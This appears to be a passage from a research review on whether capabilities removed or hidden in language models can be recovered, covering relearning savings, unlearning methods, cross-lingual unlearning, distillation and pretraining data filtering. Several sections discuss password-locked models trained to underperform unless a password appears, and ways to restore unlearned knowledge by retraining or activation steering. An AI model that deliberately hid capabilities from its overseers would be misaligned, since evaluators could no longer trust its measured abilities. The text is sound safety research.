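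Researchers have the most control with facts, because they can invent ones that no model has seen. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* used 576 invented facts, combining 12 entities, six relations such as "element", and eight answers for each relation. It screened out any fact for which the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already ranked the chosen answer first before it was trained on the facts.

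A model that relearns such a fact quickly may be benefiting from familiarity with the entity's name, the answer word or the form of the question. To separate these, the experiment gave each fact three training histories, in different copies of the model:

| History | Statement about the target entity | Other statement |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
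| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The control model's training data contained both "Myrorak" and "zoridium" but never linked them. The model with the wrong history was trained on the question about Myrorak's element, but with a false answer. Each fact was used in each role in turn, so an unusually easy fact could not favour one training history.

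All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which partly erased the old ones. After 100 steps of this, the experiment taught every copy the correct fact and measured the log-odds *L* of the right answer among the eight possible ones. The saving for a fact is

*s* = average over *u* of { [*L*<sub>learned</sub>(*u*) − *L*<sub>learned</sub>(0)] − [*L*<sub>control</sub>(*u*) − *L*<sub>control</sub>(0)] }

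where *u* is the number of relearning updates, taken at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Subtracting each model's starting value prevents the learned model's head start from counting directly as faster learning.

The average saving was 0.177 in log-odds, and it was clearly positive in all three repetitions of the experiment. A saving of that size multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.19, which would raise its probability from 50% to 54%. The model with the wrong history showed no such benefit, averaging −0.002 relative to the control. The saving therefore seems to come from memory of the particular fact rather than from practice with the question alone. However, the false answer may have interfered with the correct one and cancelled a real benefit from practice.

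Earlier learning reduced training time only slightly. A copy of the model needed about four updates to learn a fact it had never seen, and having learned the fact before reduced that by roughly 0.7 of an update, or 18%. Jain and colleagues measured much larger reductions for well-practised counting, but a skill that takes thousands of steps to learn also leaves much more room for a reduction.

The saving stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 at every point measured from step 50 to step 250 of the stream, although the learned model's lead in its answers shrank and then partly recovered. How much the model seemed to have forgotten was therefore a poor guide to how fast it would relearn. The stream never erased the lead completely, and an attempt to force it almost to zero, by training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate, destroyed the model's ability to predict text. The result therefore covers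 only partly forgotten facts, and a fact that has vanished entirely from the model's answers might behave differently.

### Late planting and long pretraining

Planted material differs from pretrained ability in ways that bias the results in opposite directions. A habit or fact learned in a short run may be easier to delete than one learned over the whole of pretraining. He et al. planted the cheating habit in fewer than 200 updates. Jain et al. found that the same fine-tuning did far less damage to counting models that had been pretrained for longer. In this respect, experiments on planted material understate how well pretrained abilities survive.

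A lock added in a short training run may also be unusually easy to undo, so experiments that use one may overstate how easily hidden abilities return. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few of the weak model's poor answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, which hints that any further training may loosen the lock.

One experiment compared two ways of putting a password lock on small transformers of 18 million parameters. In each problem, the network had to apply two or more of 32 simple functions in sequence to a string of four digits. Without the password, it had to treat 16 of the functions as if they did nothing. Some networks first learned all the functions and were then fine-tuned to lock those 16. Others learned the functions and the lock together from the start. The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations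 to unlock, and among the fine-tuned ones, longer lock training made unlocking harder. All of the networks eventually unlocked with a small number of demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues name a further difference, which they call salience. On most tasks, they trained the locked model to respond to the password with answers from another model that they had trained specially for that task. Good answers were therefore probably easier to bring out than they would be for an ability that came from pretraining. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

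The three kinds of experiment therefore don't provide equally strong evidence about a developer's restricted model. Password-locked models contain real pretrained skills, but their training rewards them for keeping those skills. Experiments with invented facts have the cleanest control, but the model saw those facts in only a few repeated sentence patterns. A fact from pretraining may appear in thousands of different documents, alongside other facts that support it. To make the invented facts more like pretrained ones, researchers could put them in one model's pretraining text and leave them out of another's, then give both models the same ordinary chat training and compare how fast they learn the facts afterwards.

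## Language models trained to forget a subject

In the experiments with planted facts, models forgot old material while learning something new. Unlearning is training intended to make a model forget. A developer chooses a forget set of examples to remove and a retain set on which the model's behaviour should not change. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. One motive is privacy law, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, because retraining a large model for every request would cost too much. If a capability survives training meant to delete it, it is less surprising that it survives ordinary fine-tuning.

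### What the training rewards

Most unlearning methods minimise the sum of two terms:

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *λ* · *L*<sub>retain</sub>

The retain term is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, or a penalty for predictions that differ from the original model's. The number *λ* sets the balance. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Its forget term is

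*L*<sub>forget</sub> = E[ log *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*) ]

averaged over the forget set, so the loss falls as the answer *y* becomes less probable. A logarithm has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing long after the answer has disappeared from the output, which can damage everything else the model does.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces this with a term that cannot fall below zero:

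*L*<sub>forget</sub> = (2/*β*) · E[ log( 1 + *r*<sup>*β*</sup> ) ], where *r* = *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's probability of an answer, and *r* is the current probability divided by *p*<sub>0</sub>. The gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2*r*<sup>*β*</sup>/(1 + *r*<sup>*β*</sup>). At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1. With *β* at 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 once an answer is a hundred times less probable than before, so training does little to lower the probability further.

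Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the network's internal activity instead of its output. If *h*(*x*) is the activity at a chosen layer and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) the original model's activity there, the two terms are

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = E‖*h*(*x*) − *c* · *u*‖² and *L*<sub>retain</sub> = E‖*h*(*x*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)‖²

where *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* a constant. Circuit Breakers only turns a representation away from its old direction, whereas RMU drives every input on the subject towards the same meaningless point.

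Other methods train the model to give wrong answers to the forget questions, or to say that it doesn't know. None of these losses measures what knowledge remains in the rest of the network, so the model can minimise them equally well by suppressing the knowledge or by deleting it.

### Testing on facts that the retraining left out

Retraining a model on the material it was made to forget can recover the old knowledge or teach it again, and testing it on the same material doesn't distinguish the two. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated these effects without a control model. They made a model unlearn a large set of independent facts, split the set at random into *T* and *V*, retrained the model on *T* only, and tested it on *V*.

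Suppose a model has been trained to forget the years of major twentieth-century events. Retraining it on the year of the first Moon landing doesn't teach it whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If it then gives the right year for the WHO, that year must already have been in its weights. The retraining may have undone a general tendency to withhold dates.

Their definition of removal is strict. Unlearning removes the WHO's founding year only if the final weights would not differ predictably had the year been 1949 and pretraining and unlearning otherwise gone exactly as before. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero. Accuracy on *V* is a practical stand-in for this mutual information.

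Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, with three collections of facts from pretraining. Besides the years, they used school and university subjects from the MMLU benchmark, sorted into categories that share little information. Each collection had five groups of 157 questions. Four groups served as *T* and the fifth as *V*, and the researchers repeated the test with a second choice of *V*. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that memorising one format would not help. Their measure was

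recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining)

Gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU and training on wrong answers all had recovery rates of at least 88% in versions where the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. Stronger unlearning did not reduce recovery much. When the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still restored most of the forgotten years.

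The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because it ignores guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25%. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one recovered to 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 83% of the margin above chance. Deeb and Roger also report the best score over several learning rates and six passes through the data, which raises the rate a little more. Neither effect is nearly large enough to suggest that unlearning deleted the knowledge.

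The results were different for invented facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random names with random birth years, then unlearned them. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers. These two methods came close to deleting the facts, since a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and that such changes are easy to reverse. They conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is on pretrained knowledge.

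They also checked whether their test would miss facts that a model had been trained to hide one at a time. They taught a model the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then froze the first half and trained it to stop giving some people's birthdays while still giving others'. The layers that had learned the birthdays didn't change during unlearning, so the facts were still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

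A low score on *V* still does not prove removal. If a network suppressed each fact in a different place, undoing the suppression of some would not undo it for the others. The test also needs facts that give no information about each other, so it does not work for skills such as arithmetic, where practising one half teaches a model something about the other.

### What later tests added

Later work has supported the 2024 result and has mostly examined where the knowledge remains and how it can be recovered. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared models' internal representations before and after unlearning and split the information about the forgotten data into components. A linear readout could still decode the data after apparently successful unlearning. They treat the component present both before and after unlearning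 as residual knowledge, and it was larger in models from which known attacks could more easily reconstruct the data.

A probe can also fail to detect knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on models trained with RMU score poorly, even though other tests recover the knowledge. A probe measures only the activations that a particular input produces, and RMU scrambles those activations while leaving most of the weights behind them unchanged.

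Questions that need a forgotten fact as an intermediate step can also reveal it. A model might no longer name Australia's capital when asked directly, yet correctly name the lake at the centre of that capital. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models, almost entirely in English, and found that such indirect questions could still reveal facts. The facts were often easy to recover, sometimes more easily through multi-step questions than through direct ones.

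Xu and colleagues sorted the outcomes by whether retraining restores the forgotten material and whether unlearning also damaged the material to be kept. In one of their tests, Yi-6B unlearned scientific abstracts and program code. Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model cut accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of retraining on that same text brought accuracy back to about 77%, so this result, unlike Deeb and Roger's, doesn't show whether the model recovered the text or learned it again.

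After up to a hundred successive deletion requests, some models collapsed on everything, and retraining did not repair them. This loss was permanent but hardly useful, because it was not confined to the target. Xu and colleagues found only one case where the loss looked both permanent and confined to the target, and they call it "seemingly" irreversible.

### Similar sentences matter more than similar topics

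Deeb and Roger's models recovered facts after training on other facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that such recovery depends mostly on the two sets of facts being written in sentences of similar form. Earlier researchers thought it depended on a shared topic.

Researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, then made it unlearn ten of the authors. They retrained it on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it would again produce the forgotten authors' full names. One set matched the test in topic, with questions about the same ten authors' birthplaces, genres or prizes. The other matched it in form, with questions about the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember.

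To measure similarity of form, the researchers counted the single-character edits *d* needed to turn one sentence into another:

Sim(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) = 1 − *d*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) / max(|*s*<sub>1</sub>|, |*s*<sub>2</sub>|)

Here |*s*| is the length of sentence *s* in characters. The name questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the forgotten questions, and the other questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

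Retraining on questions with a similar form brought back more names than retraining on questions about the same authors, under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored no names however long the retraining lasted, while name questions about other authors restored the forgotten names within a few updates. Yoon and colleagues also used both sets of questions to retrain a model that had never learned the ten authors, and it never produced any of the names. This control, which most relearning tests lack, shows that the names came from the unlearned model's weights.

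Nearly all the answers open with the same stock phrase before the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning raised the loss on this phrase much more than the loss on the name. In an invented example, a model opens with the phrase in 90% of attempts and, when it does, gives the right name 80% of the time, so the full answer appears in 72% of attempts. If unlearning cuts the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the full answer appears in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. On their explanation, any retraining that restores the phrase also restores the name, even if the retraining questions were about other people.

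As a remedy, the researchers propose varying the phrasing of the forget questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite them in many different ways before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the name questions from 0.45 to 0.22. The losses on stock words and names then rose about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning with the varied questions, no names returned during retraining. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which did less damage elsewhere. The average score on the authors the model was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions.

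This is good evidence that some unlearning fails because it suppresses a way of speaking, but weaker evidence that varied phrasing deletes the names. The forget questions changed while the retraining questions stayed the same, so the retraining became less well matched to the unlearning, and a different retraining set might recover more of the names. The model also learned the names through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that information learned this way is easier to actually remove.

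Similarity in form doesn't fully explain the recovery either. Yoon and colleagues re-ran an earlier benchmark that had attributed recovery to topic, but trained on every retraining set for the same number of steps. On questions about the Harry Potter novels, which Llama 2 knew from pretraining, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. They attribute this to the two texts' similar scores for form (0.18 and 0.19), but any two unrelated texts might score that low. Further training of any sort may have weakened the suppression.

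### Forgetting in one language and answering in another

Translating a question changes all of its wording but keeps its meaning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU's fictional authors in one language, had it unlearn 1% of them in one language, and asked about them in all five. The unlearning trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the right answer. Another model scored the answers on whether they matched the correct ones in meaning.

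The table shows the change in score, in points out of 100, when the questions were in the language the model had learned the facts in.

| Learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | in Chinese | in German | in Russian | in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
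| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning nearly always removed the answers when it was done in the language in which the model had learned the facts, but often had little effect when done in another language. It generally transferred better between languages that share a script or a family. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, while unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by only 16. German showed a similar asymmetry with English, but Chinese and Russian did not. A developer who used English to unlearn facts a model had learned in German, and tested only in English, would have greatly overestimated how much had been removed.

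The Turkish row is odd because the model trained in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning those English questions still removed most of what it could answer in Turkish. Xiang and colleagues explain this by separating finding a fact from expressing it. When they asked the model that had learned the facts in English questions in German and told it to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently find the facts from the German questions but had failed to express them in German.

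Their layer-by-layer comparison supports this. For the same question, the model's activity before and after unlearning was similar in the early and middle layers but differed in the late ones, where the model turns meaning into words. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* predicts the same pattern from theory. Activity can look similar even when a small feature has been lost, so Xiang and colleagues also tried to reverse the change.

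They took a second copy of the fine-tuned model and made it unlearn a different group of authors. The average difference in activity between this copy and the fine-tuned model, on identical English questions, gave a direction *g* for each layer. They then ran the first unlearned model and changed its activity at three neighbouring layers:

*h* ← *h* − *α* · ‖*h*‖ · *g*

This restored about 50% of the lost score in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Random directions of the same size restored much less. The direction comes from other authors and contains nothing about the forgotten ones, so the answers must have been in the weights. The English direction also restored answers in the other languages, especially Chinese, which suggests that unlearning had added a similar "don't answer" signal in every language.

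The percentages are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength *α* and the number of layers by trying them on the forgotten questions themselves. They did this to find the most that anyone could recover. The facts came from fine-tuning, so pretrained knowledge might behave differently.

### Features that a retrained model would have

Xiang and colleagues also observed that unlearning moved the model's activity away from that of the fine-tuned model, but not back to that of the original Qwen, which had never been trained on text about the authors.

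Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, studied this gap in image classifiers, not language models. Their theoretical example shows that forgetting data can require a model to learn a new feature. Each input has a simple shortcut that always predicts the label and a more complicated feature that agrees with the label in most of the data. In a small remaining group, the complicated feature disagrees with the label and is stronger, so its effects cancel across the full dataset. A model trained on everything learns only the shortcut. Once the small group is removed, the complicated feature becomes useful, and a model trained from scratch relies on it almost entirely.

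Unlearning has to start from a model that never learned the complicated feature. Dolgova and colleagues prove that training on random labels for the small group leaves the shortcut stronger than the complicated feature by a factor of (1 − *ε*)/2*ε*, where *ε* is the group's share of the data. When the group is 1% of the data, the factor is about 50, whereas in the retrained model the factor goes to zero. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained balance, but it can need nearly as much training as starting again.

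Researchers used eight unlearning methods to make a small vision model forget a fifth of its training images, and compared the results with a model retrained without them. Most of the methods did well on the usual tests, but none closely recovered the retrained model's features. To see whether this mattered, the researchers froze each network and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3% accuracy. The unlearned networks ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%, with the highest score coming from a method that had barely changed the original network. Accuracy broadly fell as more of the retrained features were missing. Adding the missing features back closed most of the gap, but adding random ones did not.

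These results complicate the relearning test, because an unlearned model that lacks general features its control has may relearn slowly for that reason alone, even if traces of the capability remain. Dolgova and colleagues found that the mismatch affected relearning. They trained a new final layer on the retained images plus half of the forgotten ones, and the further a network's features were from the retrained network's, the more the two differed in accuracy on the forgotten images, in either direction. Such a loss of features may help explain why, in the earlier comparison of image generators, models that had unlearned handwritten digits regained less than a control did. It is unclear whether language models lose features in the same way, since their pretraining is far more varied.

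### Recovery that stays incomplete

The clearest contrary evidence on pretrained knowledge comes from research on teaching. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) tried to make Mistral-7B-Instruct forget some Python programming so that it could act as a beginner for human students to teach. They did this because a capable model that is only told to act like a novice tends to slip back into expert explanations.

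Researchers collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 topics and picked the 16 most frequent topics as targets. They had a model unlearn between 10% and 50% of the questions on those topics, then tested it on 730 other questions about the same topics. The original model answered about 85% correctly. After unlearning 10% of the questions, it answered about 75% correctly, and after unlearning 40% or more, it answered fewer than half correctly.

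Song and colleagues then retrained each model on the exact questions it had unlearned, with the right answers. Every model improved, but none regained its original accuracy of 85%, and the shortfall was larger when the unlearned share was between 30% and 50%. Accuracy also rose when a second language model coached the models with explanations over several rounds of dialogue.

This loss was harder to reverse than those in the password-locked models, where a few hundred demonstrations usually restored answers to multiple-choice questions. At the 50% setting, Song and colleagues retrained on about 900 demonstrations. The difference suggests that unlearning had weakened the model's knowledge of Python and not just hidden it.

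The model's incomplete recovery of its Python skill does not show that unlearning deleted the skill. Unlearning trained the model towards three plausible wrong answers for every right one, so retraining had to undo those learned mistakes before it could add anything. The experiment also had no control model that had never known Python, so the result shows how much of the skill 900 questions can restore, but not how much survived unlearning.

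## Models retrained from outputs or never shown the subject

Song and colleagues could not tell how much Python knowledge survived unlearning, because they had no model that had never learned Python. Other researchers have built such models, either by filtering a subject out of the pretraining text or by training a new network only on the outputs of an old one. A more recent approach confines the subject to weights that the developer can later remove.

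### Two students of one teacher

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, pretrained a 100-million-parameter transformer on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They call the English-only model the oracle, because it behaves as the bilingual model would if training had removed its Korean perfectly. In a parallel experiment, they aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

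They then trained the bilingual model (the student) to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the oracle (the teacher) on both languages, a procedure called distillation. They also trained a second student on the same oracle, starting from random weights. By the end, both students' probabilities almost matched the oracle's.

Finally, the researchers trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. They tried several learning rates and used the fastest recovery at each step, so that a poorly chosen rate would not make a model appear to have forgotten more than it had. The student that had previously learned Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that began with random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The arithmetic experiment gave the same result, and the pattern held at every learning rate.

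The fresh student matches the oracle, but a small trace could remain. A relearning saving like the 18% in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* would be easy to miss when comparing two curves.

### Why the hidden part stays behind

The distillation loss for one position in a text is

*L* = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) ln( *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) )

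where *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) and *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v*. A network computes a score for each token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the slope of *L* with respect to the student's score for *v* is *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) − *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*). If the teacher gives a word 70% and the student 50%, training raises the student's score for that word in proportion to the difference of 20 points.

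This expression does not include the teacher's weights or internal activity. Suppose two teachers give identical probabilities on all the training text, but one has a complete, suppressed knowledge of Korean and the other has none. Both would produce the same updates in a given student, so a student that starts with no Korean can't learn any more of it from the first teacher than from the second.

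The same expression explains why the bilingual student kept its advantage. Once its probabilities match the teacher's, every difference is zero and training stops changing the weights, so any Korean representations left at that point will stay.

The argument applies only to knowledge that doesn't affect the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that never writes Korean might still give the right Korean word a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 0.01%. A student that copies the full list of probabilities would learn that difference.

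### Copying a model that has unlearned

Developers usually have no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models instead. They made each one with RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, or a method that trains the model to give every token equal probability on the forget set. They then distilled each unlearned model into a fresh network of the same design.

The fresh networks always relearned the forgotten skill more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model pretrained without that skill. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher got 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher. Distillation copies a teacher's faults, including any unwanted skill the teacher still has.

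The advantage over filtering is in the labelling. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation text needed none, while a filter has to judge everything. The disadvantage is that the developer must train a whole new network. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper variant, called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

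*θ*<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − *α*) *θ*<sub>unlearned</sub> + *αβN*

*N* is a set of random weights like those used to start a new network, *β* scales them, and *α* sets the amount of damage. With *α* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20, and a random value of 0.30 then adds only 0.018. The damaged model then learns by distillation from the undamaged unlearned model until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the skills to keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

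With more damage, relearning was slower and the repair took more compute. In the Korean experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair, and even an *α* of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only from about 0.55. At the strongest settings, the repaired models resisted relearning about as well as a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. The amount of noise mattered much less than *α*, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At intermediate settings, UNDO probably weakens a capability without deleting it, because each new weight still contains part of the old one.

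Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a finished language model with 2 billion parameters. They measured forgetting with WMDP, whose four-option questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and computer security. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's average score on the general benchmark MMLU fell by 4.88%, and some other methods balanced forgetting and general ability about as well. The researchers blame the short repair phase, which used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but UNDO's clear successes come only from very small networks.

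### Students that share the teacher's starting weights

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can acquire traits that the text doesn't seem to contain if both models start from the same weights, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, a teacher with a strong preference for some animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them acquired the preference, although the researchers had filtered out every reference to the animal.

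The original explanation concerns the starting weights. Suppose that both networks start from *θ*<sub>0</sub> and that fine-tuning then moves the teacher by a small amount *δ*. Its outputs change by roughly *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves along *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

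*δ*<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ* = ‖*Jδ*‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the student moves towards the teacher's update or at right angles to it. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student must share the teacher's starting weights, because it needs the same internal structures to trace a shift in the outputs back to the preference that caused it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared starting weights help greatly but are not strictly necessary. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted how many preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did. The table covers 160-million-parameter Pythia models.

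| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability, among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Skills can also transfer this way. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a public model with 1.5 billion parameters to write better code. They then asked this teacher thousands of questions unrelated to programming, each a choice between two ordinary words to which the original model gave almost equal probability. They trained a copy of the original model on 5,664 of the teacher's one-word answers. The copy solved 51.2% of the problems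 in a coding benchmark, compared with 45.9% for a control trained on the same words paired with the wrong questions. The 95% interval for the difference was wide, from 1.2 to 9.6 points.

In both studies the teacher openly had the preference or skill, so neither shows that a suppressed capability would pass to a student. They still suggest that a developer who uses distillation to remove something should start the student from new random weights. UNDO's damaged networks keep a share of the teacher's weights, so they don't meet this condition.

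### Filtering the pretraining text

The most direct way to produce a model without a capability is never to teach it that capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text about the biology that WMDP covers. They used a list of key terms to find suspect documents. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. With the weaker filter, a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents from the final stage and approved some of them, so only 4.96% were removed there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train a model.

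Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side and was scored on the probability it gave each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. On ordinary multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models trained with Circuit Breakers. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall.

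The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of further training on text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as the post-training methods could resist. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not improve the filtered models on the subject, but it quickly undid the restriction in models restricted with Circuit Breakers.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms. It is about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject, but the model could still learn it with enough training, as any other model could.

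Filtered models can also use information supplied in the prompt. Researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave filtered models each one with the abstract that contained the answer. The models answered well because filtering had removed the facts but not the general skills of reading and reasoning. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, so a developer who wants a model that neither knows the facts nor uses them when they are supplied may need to suppress a skill as well as filter the training data.

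The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with deliberately false statements about the subject, but this often raised the models' scores instead. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better on a multiple-choice test. A rise in such a score after further training may therefore partly reflect familiarity rather than knowledge.

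Filtering also seems better suited to removing facts than tendencies. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out sometimes resisted harmful requests less well after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without special knowledge. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments cover only one subject.

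OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining text of these two open-weight models. OpenAI also trained the larger model further to see whether it could reach the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber capability, and concluded that it could not. There was no unfiltered version for comparison, so this test can't show how much the filter contributed.

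### Documents or single words

Filtering out whole documents about a subject misses short passages on it in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French although its training documents were in English, because a few of them quoted a sentence or two of French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. One method left medical tokens out of the loss, and the other also replaced them in the input with a blank marker.

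Replacing tokens worked best, and its effect grew with model size. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology than unfiltered models, but no worse in other sciences or the humanities.

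These models' answers give some idea of how a model responds when it lacks knowledge of a subject. Unlike models trained to refuse, they tried to answer and failed in many different ways. One called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then repeated the word "bacteria". Another gave a fluent but false account of why lips become dry.

A linear probe on the filtered models' internal activity still distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on the unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But probes on the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were mainly separating text like their training data from text unlike it. Detecting a subject with a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model knows it. A better probe would test for the distinctions that an informed model makes within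 the subject.

The relearning results are less one-sided than those of O'Brien and colleagues. After token replacement, the largest model needed 13 times as many tokens to match the unfiltered model on medical text as it needed after RMU. After document filtering, it needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU. The two studies used different subjects, sizes and measures. Medicine also appears in far more kinds of ordinary text than the biology in WMDP, so a document filter may have missed more of it.

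### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering depends on accurate labels, because an unwanted document mislabelled as safe trains the whole network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this effect with Selective Gradient Masking. They reserved a few neurons and attention heads in each layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to the subject updated only the reserved weights, and the network processed text labelled as safe with those weights switched off. Text with no clear label updated all the weights. After pretraining, they set the reserved weights to zero.

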